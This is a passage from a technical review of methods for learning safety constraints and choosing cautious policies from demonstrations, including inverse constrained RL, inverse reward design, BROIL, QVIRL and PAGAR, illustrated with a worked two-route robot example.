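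Choosing bans greedily is much faster than trying every combination. Scobee and Sastry prove that after i steps, the chosen bans remove at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best i bans could remove. This bound is 75% for two bans and never falls below 63%. The theorem guarantees a good explanation of the demonstrations, but the expert may not actually follow the inferred rules.

In a test on a 9 by 9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that an agent heading for the goal would hardly ever make. False constraints became more common with fewer demonstrations and a lower stopping threshold.

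Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They got the known reward by applying ordinary IRL to demonstrations of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. Under the inferred constraints, people were unlikely to enter any cell of the obstacle, but three of the constraints prohibited cells outside it.

### A neural constraint

Checking candidates one by one is impractical when states are continuous, and the greedy algorithm also needs the transition probabilities. Anwar and colleagues replace the set C with a neural network ζ(s, a), whose output is close to 1 for permitted pairs and close to 0 for forbidden ones. The score ζ(τ) of a trajectory is the product of its steps' scores, and it takes the place of the test "τ avoids C" in the likelihood. The gradient is then

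(average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the policy's trajectories)

where the policy is the best one under the current constraint. The algorithm alternates between training this policy and updating ζ.

Suppose ζ starts with the same small ban on every cell of the two-route layout, so there is almost no constraint. The policy then takes the short route about 52% of the time. The expert never enters the wet cell, so the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to log ζ(wet cell) is 0 − 0.52 = −0.52. For each dry cell the slope is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52, and for the start and the goal it is zero because they are on both routes. The score of the wet cell therefore falls, and the policy moves to the long route.

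An extra term in the objective penalises low scores, so that the network forbids as little as possible. The policy step maximises the reward plus an entropy bonus, with a limit on the average of 1 − ζ(τ). Because the network never outputs exactly 1, this limit must be slightly above zero. Training therefore treats the theory's hard constraint as a soft one, and the method does not guarantee that the final policy never violates the true constraint.

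In one experiment, an agent earns 3 points whenever it drives onto a golden tile on a rectangular track. Without a constraint, it steps back and forth on a single tile and outscores the expert, who drives around the track as intended. In two others, a simulated cheetah and a simulated ant can run backwards more easily than forwards, but a hidden constraint forbids them to go further back than x = −3. With ICRL, all three agents reached the expert's level. A version of GAIL that was also given the reward did equally well.

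The methods differed when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned on the ant to two other agents, a simple point robot and an ant with two disabled legs. Only ICRL's constraint let them reach the expert's level. With the constraint from the GAIL variant or from a plain classifier, the agents never broke the rule but earned less reward than agents with no constraint. Those two constraints had apparently banned too much, which the test on the original ant couldn't show.

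### Whether a penalty is enough

On the robot's original layout, a penalty of more than 0.09 for entering the wet cell keeps an optimal robot out of it as effectively as a ban would. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ICRL's extra machinery is therefore unnecessary. The usual algorithms solve three nested problems to find a cost function c, a multiplier λ that sets the cost's weight, and a policy that maximises r − λc. Hugessen and colleagues prove that the multiplier is redundant if every positive multiple of an allowed cost function is also allowed, because the learner can absorb λ into c. Without the multiplier, the problem is ordinary IRL with part of the reward already known.

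They tested this on five simulated robots from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where most of the constraints restrict how far an agent may move along one axis. Their basic version already violated the constraints less often than the standard ICRL method. They then made three changes:

- a penalty on any cost the network assigned to the expert's own trajectories;
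- separate value estimates for the reward and the cost;
- periodic resets of the last layer of the cost's value network.

The full version earned significantly more reward before the first violation on all four summary statistics and had a significantly lower violation rate on three. Most of the gain in reward came from the penalty on the expert's costs.

Both methods also kept violation rates near zero when 20%, 50% or 80% of the cheetah's demonstrations contained violations. But results varied widely between the five random seeds, and the two methods trained their policies with different reinforcement learning algorithms, so Hugessen and colleagues don't claim that IRL is better in every case.

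Yue and colleagues reply that a penalty matched to one environment can be too small in another. In their example, an unsafe path has a reward of 2 and a safe one has a reward of 1, and the expert takes the safe path. A correction of −1.1 on the unsafe path explains this choice, since it lowers that path's reward to 0.9. If the original rewards then change to 2.1 and 0.9, the corrected reward for the unsafe path is 1.0, and the agent takes it. The two-route robot with a penalty of 0.1 has the same problem.

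| Situation | Short route with the penalty | Dry route | Robot with the penalty | Robot with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 0.72 | 0.729 | stays dry | stays dry |
| The goal is worth 2 | 1.53 | 1.458 | enters the water | stays dry |
| The dry route has ten cells | 0.72 | 0.314 | enters the water | stays dry |

For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that every cost function consistent with the expert's behaviour still works in a new environment wherever breaking the constraint would increase reward in both environments. The guarantee doesn't cover forbidden actions that would not have increased the original expert's reward. It also doesn't extend to soft constraints, because reward can outweigh a cost that the agent is sometimes allowed to incur.

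The comparison of the two approaches used four grid worlds. In the new environments, the reward for reaching the goal was between 2 and 15 instead of 1, and moves went wrong 10% of the time instead of 5%. The learned corrections led to unsafe policies there, while agents with the learned constraints had costs near zero and rewards close to the expert's. The test favoured constraints, since a larger goal reward can outweigh a fixed penalty.

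Learning a constraint takes more data, according to the same paper. The upper bound on the number of samples contains an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9. The corrections also converged faster on the original grids.

Hugessen and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection about transfer, pointing out that a designer can use the function learned by IRL as a constraint in a new task and find a new multiplier for it there. The disagreement is then more about how the designer uses the learned function than about the learning algorithm. Using the function as a constraint requires it to behave like a cost. A bonus of 0.2 on the robot's first dry cell also explains the expert's behaviour, because it raises the return of the long route to 0.909, but it does not constrain entering the water. Hugessen and colleagues discourage such solutions by favouring positive costs that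 are close to zero wherever the expert goes.

Whether the ban should be transferred depends on why the expert avoids water. If water would destroy the robot, the last column of the table is correct. If the expert only mildly dislikes water, with a true weight of −0.2, crossing it on the ten-cell layout earns 0.63, and the ban loses half of that. Demonstrations on the original layout are consistent with either motive.

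Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations*, also combine reward and safety in one quantity. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, gives each state-action pair a Q-value that depends on both the task's reward and the assessed safety of the states. It then seeks a policy that maximizes the likelihood of the most promising trajectories, as judged against the demonstrations. They compare SafeQIL with existing ICRL methods on benchmark tasks. Yue and colleagues' objection seems to apply here too, since a higher task reward could offset a low safety score.

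### Constraints from several tasks

Demonstrations of different tasks help the learner distinguish cells that a rule forbids from cells that were merely out of the expert's way. If an expert on a second task uses the robot's detour, the learner can no longer ban it, whatever β it assumes. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) learns a constraint shared across tasks. For each task, the method trains a policy to maximise that task's known reward under the current constraint. It then adjusts the constraint to separate the states these policies visit from those the experts visit. Finally, it uses the learned constraint to train a control barrier function, which keeps a system inside a safe region by limiting its actions at each moment, much as a shield does.

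More tasks don't remove every ambiguity. Suppose any robot that steps onto a patch of ice slides into the water beyond it. A ban on the ice and a ban on the water exclude the same trajectories, so they have the same likelihood for every task. A robot with better grip could cross the ice safely, but only the ban on the water would allow it to.

### When the reward is unknown too

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) avoids the need for a known reward by asking less of the demonstrators. They may pursue different goals, and they don't have to be optimal, but all of them must be safe. The method, CoCoRL, assumes that each constraint limits a weighted sum of feature expectations:

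**c**ⱼ · μ(π) ≤ ξⱼ for every constraint j

The weights **c**ⱼ and the limits ξⱼ are unknown. But if two policies satisfy such an inequality, so does any policy whose feature expectations are a mixture of theirs, because its cost is the same mixture of their costs. Every policy whose feature expectations lie in the convex hull of the demonstrators' (the set of all their mixtures) is therefore safe.

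In the robot example, suppose one demonstrator always takes the long route, which gives feature expectations of (0, 0.729) for the wet cell and the goal, and another stays at the start, which gives (0, 0). A policy that takes the six-step detour has (0, 0.531), which lies between them, so the method permits the detour although nobody demonstrated it. A policy that ever enters the water lies outside the convex hull of the demonstrations, so the method excludes it. If a third demonstrator safely takes the short route on one run in ten, the hull grows to include a policy that does so on one run in twenty.

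The paper also proves that without further assumptions, no set of policies larger than the hull is certain to be safe. A designer can then choose a new reward and look for the best policy inside the hull by solving another constrained MDP.

This guarantee requires no model of how experts make mistakes, which is unusual among methods that learn from behaviour, but it does depend on the features. If the detour crosses mud that damages the robot and no feature records mud, the hull still contains the detour. The guarantee also applies to averages over runs, and it holds exactly only when the feature expectations are exact. Estimates from a finite number of recorded runs can place an unsafe policy inside the hull.

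### How certain a constraint is

The likelihood also gives a level of confidence that a constraint exists. If there are only two routes and the robot's wet cell is forbidden with a prior probability of 50%, then at β = 1 Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 1/(1 + 0.48ⁿ) after n demonstrations of the long route, which passes 95% after five demonstrations. At β = 20, two are enough, because an unconstrained expert would then take the short route 83% of the time.

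For safety, knowing that a cell is permitted is more useful than knowing that it is forbidden. In the earlier example of the harmless detour, with β = 20 and the wet cell already banned, ten demonstrations of the long route raise the probability that the detour is forbidden only from 50% to about 55%. A designer who permits a cell only when this probability is below 5% would have to ban the detour until someone demonstrated it, so a strict safety requirement leads back to banning most unvisited cells. Liu and colleagues' survey lists confidence-aware estimation, the approach of *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), among the methods for demonstrations that cover only part of the environment.

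Examples of unsafe behaviour would reduce this uncertainty, but collecting them can be dangerous. In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, Peng and Billard (2024) learn constraints without labelled violations. They treat all demonstrated states as safe and train a policy to earn a high reward. This policy visits both safe and unsafe states. Their method treats these states as unlabelled, whereas an ordinary classifier would mark them all as unsafe. It then identifies which are likely to be unsafe, under an assumption about how the data are distributed.

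Once the policy learns to avoid a forbidden region, new samples no longer include that region, and the network may forget the constraint. Peng and Billard therefore keep samples from earlier rounds. On three simulated robots, their method inferred constraints more accurately and produced safer policies than the baseline. A different task may not satisfy the assumption about the data.

### Rules about the order of events

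All the bans so far concern single states, actions or features. Some safety rules depend on the past, such as "don't enter the operating theatre before washing your hands". In temporal logic, the coffee robot's version is

¬office U coffee

which means that the robot stays out of the office until it has fetched coffee.

Banning a cell or an action cannot represent this rule, because a coffee run also uses every state-action pair on the forbidden direct route. The likelihood calculation still works if the constraint excludes whole trajectories. Suppose the known reward is 1 for reaching the office, and the robot can only go straight there or fetch coffee first. With β = 1, ten coffee runs have a likelihood of about 0.00044 without the rule and 1 with it.

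Scobee and Sastry describe a 2018 method by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues for calculating the posterior probability that an agent is trying to satisfy a specification, which is either true or false of its whole trajectory. Scobee and Sastry suggest that their own algorithm could extend to such specifications because it already tracks which features a trajectory has encountered.

Learning these rules is difficult because there are so many candidates. With ten events, there are 90 rules of the form "not A before B" and 2⁹⁰ sets of such rules, and temporal logic can express many other patterns. A learner has to restrict the form of the rules, prefer short ones, or search without trying them all. Liu and colleagues also mention letting a neural network assign a cost to an entire trajectory. This is more flexible, but it loses the main advantage of a logical rule, that a person can read it.

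A model checker can also check a logical rule directly, so CEGAL could use a learned rule in place of a hand-written one. The guarantee would then cover the learned rule, including any mistakes in it. As with the one-node reward machine, a learner biased toward fewer rules would leave out the coffee rule if the only corridor to the office passed the coffee machine.

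## Choosing a policy when several rewards remain possible

A learner can keep all the rewards that fit the demonstrations and look for a policy that performs acceptably under most or all of them.

### Mean, worst case and regret

When the dry route has ten cells and g = 1, the two-route robot earns 0.314 by taking it, whatever the weight on the wet cell. Suppose this weight is −0.2 with probability 0.8 and −1.2 with probability 0.2.

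| | w = −0.2 | w = −1.2 | Mean return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.63 | −0.27 | 0.45 | −0.27 | 0.584 |
| Long route | 0.314 | 0.314 | 0.314 | 0.314 | 0.316 |

A robot that maximises the mean return takes the short route. It would do the same if it were certain that w was −0.4, the average of the two weights, so this rule ignores the robot's uncertainty. A robot that maximises its worst return takes the long route. A robot that minimises its largest regret also takes the long route, because the short route could fall 0.584 below the best return and the long route at most 0.316. If the robot may also choose at random, taking the short route on 35% of runs lowers the largest regret to 0.205, but randomising can't improve the worst return.

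The two cautious criteria can lead to different choices. If the worse weight is −0.6 instead of −1.2, the short route earns at least 0.27. Under the worst-case rule, the robot still takes the long route, giving up a possible gain of 0.316 to avoid a possible loss of 0.044. Under the regret rule, it takes the short route through the water.

The worst-case rule also depends on where each reward has its zero, and potential shaping can move that zero by a different amount for each candidate. If we subtract the short route's return under each candidate from both routes' returns, neither candidate's ranking of the routes changes. The short route's return is now 0 under both candidates, while the long route's is −0.316 under one and 0.584 under the other, so the worst-case rule now picks the short route. These shifts don't change regret, because it compares two returns under the same reward, but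 regret does depend on the reward's scale. Doubling the first candidate reward raises the long route's largest regret to 0.632, and the regret rule then also picks the short route.

### A written reward as evidence

The goal remains uncertain even when someone writes the reward by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward that sends a robot to a target quickly and keeps it off the grass. She has only grass and dirt in mind, but the robot later encounters lava. If it takes the reward literally, it may drive into the lava, because the reward doesn't penalise doing so.

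Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

P(written weights | **w**) ∝ exp(β **w** · φ̃)

Here **w** is the list of true weights, φ̃ contains the feature expectations of a robot that follows the written reward on the training map, and β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a posterior over **w**. The training map contains no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero whatever reward Alice writes. So if the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior.

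The calculation takes a lot of compute because it compares the written reward with every other reward the designer could have written, and each alternative requires solving a planning problem. One shortcut is to sample a limited number of alternatives. The other is to solve the training map with the written reward, treat the resulting behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and run maximum entropy IRL on them.

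The robot then samples weights from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. It can choose the worst weights once for a whole trajectory or separately at each step. Suppose one candidate penalises red ground and another penalises blue. A path over one red and one blue cell incurs one penalty under either candidate, but the step-by-step rule counts two. This stricter rule was substantially more robust in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that it compensates for imperfect sampling, since different sampled rewards can penalise different dangerous terrains, whereas the whole-trajectory rule needs a single reward that penalises all of them.

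They also had to choose a zero point for the candidate rewards. If the initial state has a value of zero under every candidate, an uncertain robot stays where it is. Setting the average training behaviour to zero instead makes the robot fall back on what it did in training. This worked best on their maps, where a familiar kind of path was usually still available.

The experiments used grids with 70% dirt and 30% grass for training, and added 5% lava for testing. In the easier version, the robot had a feature for each terrain. In the harder one, it received 50 numbers per cell, and the designer had scored the target +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2 without thinking of lava. Robots that treated the reward as evidence entered the lava less often than those that took it literally. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into target, dirt or grass, because it could mistake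 lava for the target.

The same caution makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the set of possible true rewards can differ from the set of rewards a designer can write. A designer who can only write simple rewards may still want something complicated.

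### Between the mean and the worst case

Under a purely worst-case rule, a very improbable reward can determine the choice of policy. Risk measures instead evaluate a policy over a chosen share of the posterior. The value at risk at level α is the highest return that a policy reaches with probability at least α. For the robot's short route, it is 0.63 at α = 0.8 and −0.27 at α = 0.95.

In 2018, Brown and Niekum used this measure to give high-confidence bounds on how well a policy performs under an unknown reward. The basic calculation is to sample rewards from the posterior, evaluate the policy under each one and take the required quantile of the results, so the bound is only as reliable as the posterior. For the short route, the upper bound on regret is zero at 80% confidence and 0.584 at 95%.

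Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, explain why value at risk is a poor target for choosing a policy. Finding the policy that maximises it is NP-hard, and it ignores everything beyond the quantile. If the robot's worse weight were −100, the short route's value at risk at α = 0.8 would still be 0.63. Their method, BROIL, uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst 1 − α of the posterior. At α = 0.8 this is −0.27 for the short route, and it would fall to about −89 with a weight of −100. BROIL looks for the policy that maximises

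λ · (mean return) + (1 − λ) · CVaR

At λ = 1 the objective includes only the mean, and at λ = 0 only the bad cases. With α = 0.8, the robot's two routes tie at λ ≈ 0.81, so the robot crosses the water only if λ is higher. The problem is a linear programme whose variables are how often the policy takes each action in each state. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

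In their first test, a factory decides whether to replace machine parts at four stages of ageing. Doing nothing costs little on average but might cost a great deal, and this possible cost grows as the machine ages. With 2,000 sampled rewards and α = 0.99, the policy for λ = 1 never replaces parts, while the policy for λ = 0 sometimes replaces them at the second and third stages and always does at the fourth. Intermediate values of λ lower the expected return slightly but greatly improve the worst cases.

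The second test again shows how much the reference point matters. A single demonstration crosses only white cells, and the learner must decide whether a shortcut over red cells is safe. With λ = 0 and returns measured directly, the policy crosses a red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and a shorter path offers some protection against that. If BROIL instead measures the policy's return relative to the demonstrator's, the policy for λ = 0 avoids red cells entirely. The demonstrator also crossed white cells, so a high penalty on them counts much less against the policy, but the demonstrator never risked a penalty on red cells.

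Both forms did better than maximum entropy IRL and an earlier worst-case method across the sampled rewards. This comparison used the posterior that BROIL had optimised against, so it doesn't test whether the posterior was right. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the objective to continuous actions and unknown dynamics.

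Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) also use CVaR in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but they assume that the reward itself varies from one occasion to the next, as when a robot's grip on a fragile object sometimes damages it. If the robot's penalty for water were 0.2 on most visits and 1.2 on some, even an expert who knew this exactly would face a risk. BROIL deals with a reward that is fixed but unknown, so better evidence could remove the risk.

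### An unknown tile

QVIRL, the fast Bayesian method of Bajgar and colleagues, also gives a posterior that can be used to choose a policy. In one small grid, the learner knows the reward of every tile except one, which has a prior with mean −1 and standard deviation 10. A single demonstration doesn't show whether the expert would cross that tile. From the corner below it, the agent can reach the goal by crossing the tile or going around. Under the posterior's mean reward, crossing is worth 8.0 and going around 5.2, so the agent crosses. When it subtracts two standard deviations from the mean, crossing is worth 2.7, and the agent goes around. If the value of crossing falls in proportion to the number of standard deviations subtracted, subtracting one would leave about 5.3, and the agent would still cross.

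A larger test used 100 random 8 by 8 grids with five short demonstrations each. Returns are scaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the best policy under the true reward. The last two columns use posterior samples from ValueWalk, the slower sampler from 2024.

| Policy | True reward | Average over the posterior | Worst 10% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
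| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

Caution lowered QVIRL's average return by about 17 points and raised its return in the worst tenth by less than one point, well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues take QVIRL's lower score there as a sign that its posterior is less accurate in the tail than at the mean. The last row shows what a cautious policy gives up. The policy that is actually best looks risky under the posterior because it does nothing to avoid states that the demonstrations don't cover.

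### Task alignment and PAGAR

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a learner doesn't need the expert's exact reward, or even an optimal policy, as long as its policy accomplishes the task. They define a task as a ranking of policies and a set of acceptable ones. A reward is task-aligned if every acceptable policy earns more under it than every unacceptable one.

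Alignment requires more than explaining the demonstrations. Suppose the robot is on its original layout, where the long route earns 0.729, a six-step detour earns 0.531, and both of these dry routes are acceptable. With w = −0.2, the long route is optimal, so the reward explains the expert's behavior. But the short route earns 0.63, more than the acceptable detour, so the reward is misaligned. It is aligned only when w is below about −0.31.

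The learner can't tell which rewards are aligned, so Zhou and Li keep a set of candidates. In the simplest version, the set contains every reward under which at most k policies outperform the expert. Suppose there are n acceptable policies and k is large enough for the set to include an aligned reward. A policy is then certainly acceptable if, under every reward in the set, fewer than n policies do at least as well, counting itself, because under the aligned reward all n acceptable policies would outperform an unacceptable one.

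Policies are usually too numerous to count, so the practical version replaces k with a number δ:

(return of the demonstrations) − (best achievable return) ≥ δ

With δ = −0.1, the best policy may beat the demonstrations by at most 0.1. This has the same form as the limit on regret in the feasible reward set for imperfect demonstrators. PAGAR, which first appeared in *PAGAR* (2023), looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over this set. It trains two policies, a protagonist that it will return and an antagonist that shows how much return is possible:

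1. Run both policies to collect trajectories.
2. Improve the antagonist on the current reward.
3. Improve the protagonist on the same reward, using both its own trajectories and the antagonist's.
4. Change the reward to widen the antagonist's lead, with a penalty if the reward leaves the set.
5. Repeat, then return the protagonist.

For the robot on the ten-cell layout with candidate weights of −0.2 and −1.2, no single reward is stable. If the reward stays at −0.2, the protagonist learns to cross the water, and the search switches to −1.2. At equilibrium, the search uses −0.2 about 65% of the time and the protagonist takes the short route on 35% of runs. Ordinary adversarial IRL, by contrast, is designed to reach an equilibrium at one reward.

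The guarantee comes from bounding the policy's regret. On the original layout with w = −1.2, any single-route policy with a regret below 0.198 must take a dry route, because 0.198 is the gap between the long route and the detour. Suppose that the demonstrations match the expert's policy exactly and δ = −0.1. The expert's regret is then at most 0.1 under every candidate, so the policy with the smallest worst-case regret also has a regret of at most 0.1 under every candidate. This is below 0.198, so the policy is acceptable. With δ = −0.3 the argument fails, because 0.3 exceeds 0.198.

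Zhou and Li's theorem uses two thresholds for each aligned reward. The lower one is the smallest return of any acceptable policy. The upper one is the highest return at which the reward still splits policies as the task does, with every policy at or above it ranking at least as high as every policy below it. The theorem has two conditions:

- The set contains an aligned reward, and under the aligned rewards the gap from the best return down to the upper threshold is always smaller than the gap between the thresholds.
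- Some policy is close enough to the demonstrations. Its regret is at most L·W − δ, where W is the distance between its trajectories and the demonstrations, and L is how fast the reward can change with that distance. For each aligned reward, this limit must fit into the first gap. For each misaligned one, it must be less than the smallest second gap.

The protagonist is then acceptable. If the limit is no larger than the smallest first gap for every reward in the set, the protagonist also reaches the upper threshold. Zhou and Li expect the first condition to hold more easily for tasks whose only outcomes are success and failure.

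The second condition can be much stricter than the simple argument requires. If an aligned reward's best policy is also the best for the task, the upper threshold equals the best return and the first gap is zero, so the condition requires perfectly matched demonstrations and δ = 0. All of these gaps also depend on which policies are acceptable, which the learner doesn't know.

The experiments tested PAGAR as an addition to existing algorithms. On two MiniGrid tasks, unlocking a door and crossing a room divided by walls, it learned good policies from 10 demonstrations with less experience than GAIL or VAIL, a variant of GAIL. With only one demonstration, it also needed much less experience than VAIL. In a transfer test, the demonstrations came from maps with one wall, and the agents trained on maps with two or three walls or four rooms. PAGAR did better in this test than GAIL, VAIL and IQ-Learn,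 a method that learns Q-values directly.

The clearest results come from simulated robots that learned only from recorded data. PAGAR extended RECOIL, an imitation method for this setting. The table gives average scores over four random seeds.

| Robot | RECOIL | With PAGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.87 ± 2.69 | 111.16 ± 0.51 |
| Cheetah | 80.84 ± 17.62 | 92.94 ± 0.10 |
| Walker | 108.40 ± 0.04 | 108.40 ± 0.12 |
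| Ant | 113.34 ± 2.78 | 121 ± 5.86 |

The gains are modest, and the walker shows none. RECOIL doesn't learn an explicit reward, so Zhou and Li had to add one to combine the methods, which may account for part of the difference. The robots were also trained and tested in the same environment, where a misaligned reward does the least harm. The transfer test on the grids is closer to the problem PAGAR is meant to solve.

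### How wide the set should be

If the true reward lies outside the set of candidate rewards, a cautious policy can still be badly wrong. Suppose the robot's true weight is −1.2 on the ten-cell layout, but the learner considers only −0.2 and −0.6. Minimax regret sends the robot through the water. Its worst-case regret appears to be 0.044, but its actual regret is 0.584. No calculation using only the rewards in the set would reveal the mistake. If the set is too wide, however, the robot avoids anything it hasn't seen.

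| Method | What sets the width | What sets the caution |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The prior, the training map and the designer's assumed skill | Planning for the worst sampled weights |
| BROIL | Any prior or posterior over rewards | α and λ |
| QVIRL | The prior and the expert's assumed consistency | CVaR, or a number of standard deviations |
| PAGAR | δ and the form of the reward network | Minimax regret |

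An optimal expert's demonstration on the original layout shows only that w is at most −0.09, so the designer has to assume how bad water could be, and that assumption decides the route. If the lower limit on w is −1, the short route's largest regret on the ten-cell layout is 0.404 and the long route's is 0.415, so a robot that minimises its largest regret and sticks to one route crosses the water. If the limit is −1.1, the short route's largest regret rises to 0.494 and the robot takes the long route.

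QVIRL's good results on random grids relied on this kind of knowledge. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of states, but Bajgar and colleagues had drawn the rewards from the same distribution they used as the prior, and had given the learner the exact value for the expert's consistency. When they gave it a wrong value instead, a slight underestimate, which widens the posterior, seemed to do less harm than an overestimate.

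A prior can also be so cautious that no data can correct it. In *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) estimate how risky it is for a robot to hold one object near another, such as water near electronics. A pretrained vision-language model supplies the prior, and videos of people handling objects safely supply the likelihood. If the prior probability that a pair of objects is safe is zero, the posterior is also zero, whatever the videos show. They therefore weaken the prior as distance increases, so that at two metres a prior probability of zero becomes about 0.63.

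PAGAR has no explicit prior, but tuning it takes information about the task beyond the demonstrations, although Zhou and Li say it needs none. They treat the width of the set as an adjustable parameter that starts small and changes according to how well the learned policy does, so someone has to judge whether that policy accomplished the task. This may be easy when a robot either reaches its target or doesn't, but it is much harder when a failure would show up only in a situation that nobody has tested.

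None of these methods can set the width from behaviour alone, but a learner can ask for the missing information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to dealing with misspecified rewards. In the lunar lander simulation, Bajgar and colleagues let QVIRL choose the starting states of new demonstrations, in one version to reduce the risk of high regret. QVIRL improved substantially faster this way than with randomly chosen starting states. For the robot, being told whether the water is worse than −0.551 would settle which route to take.
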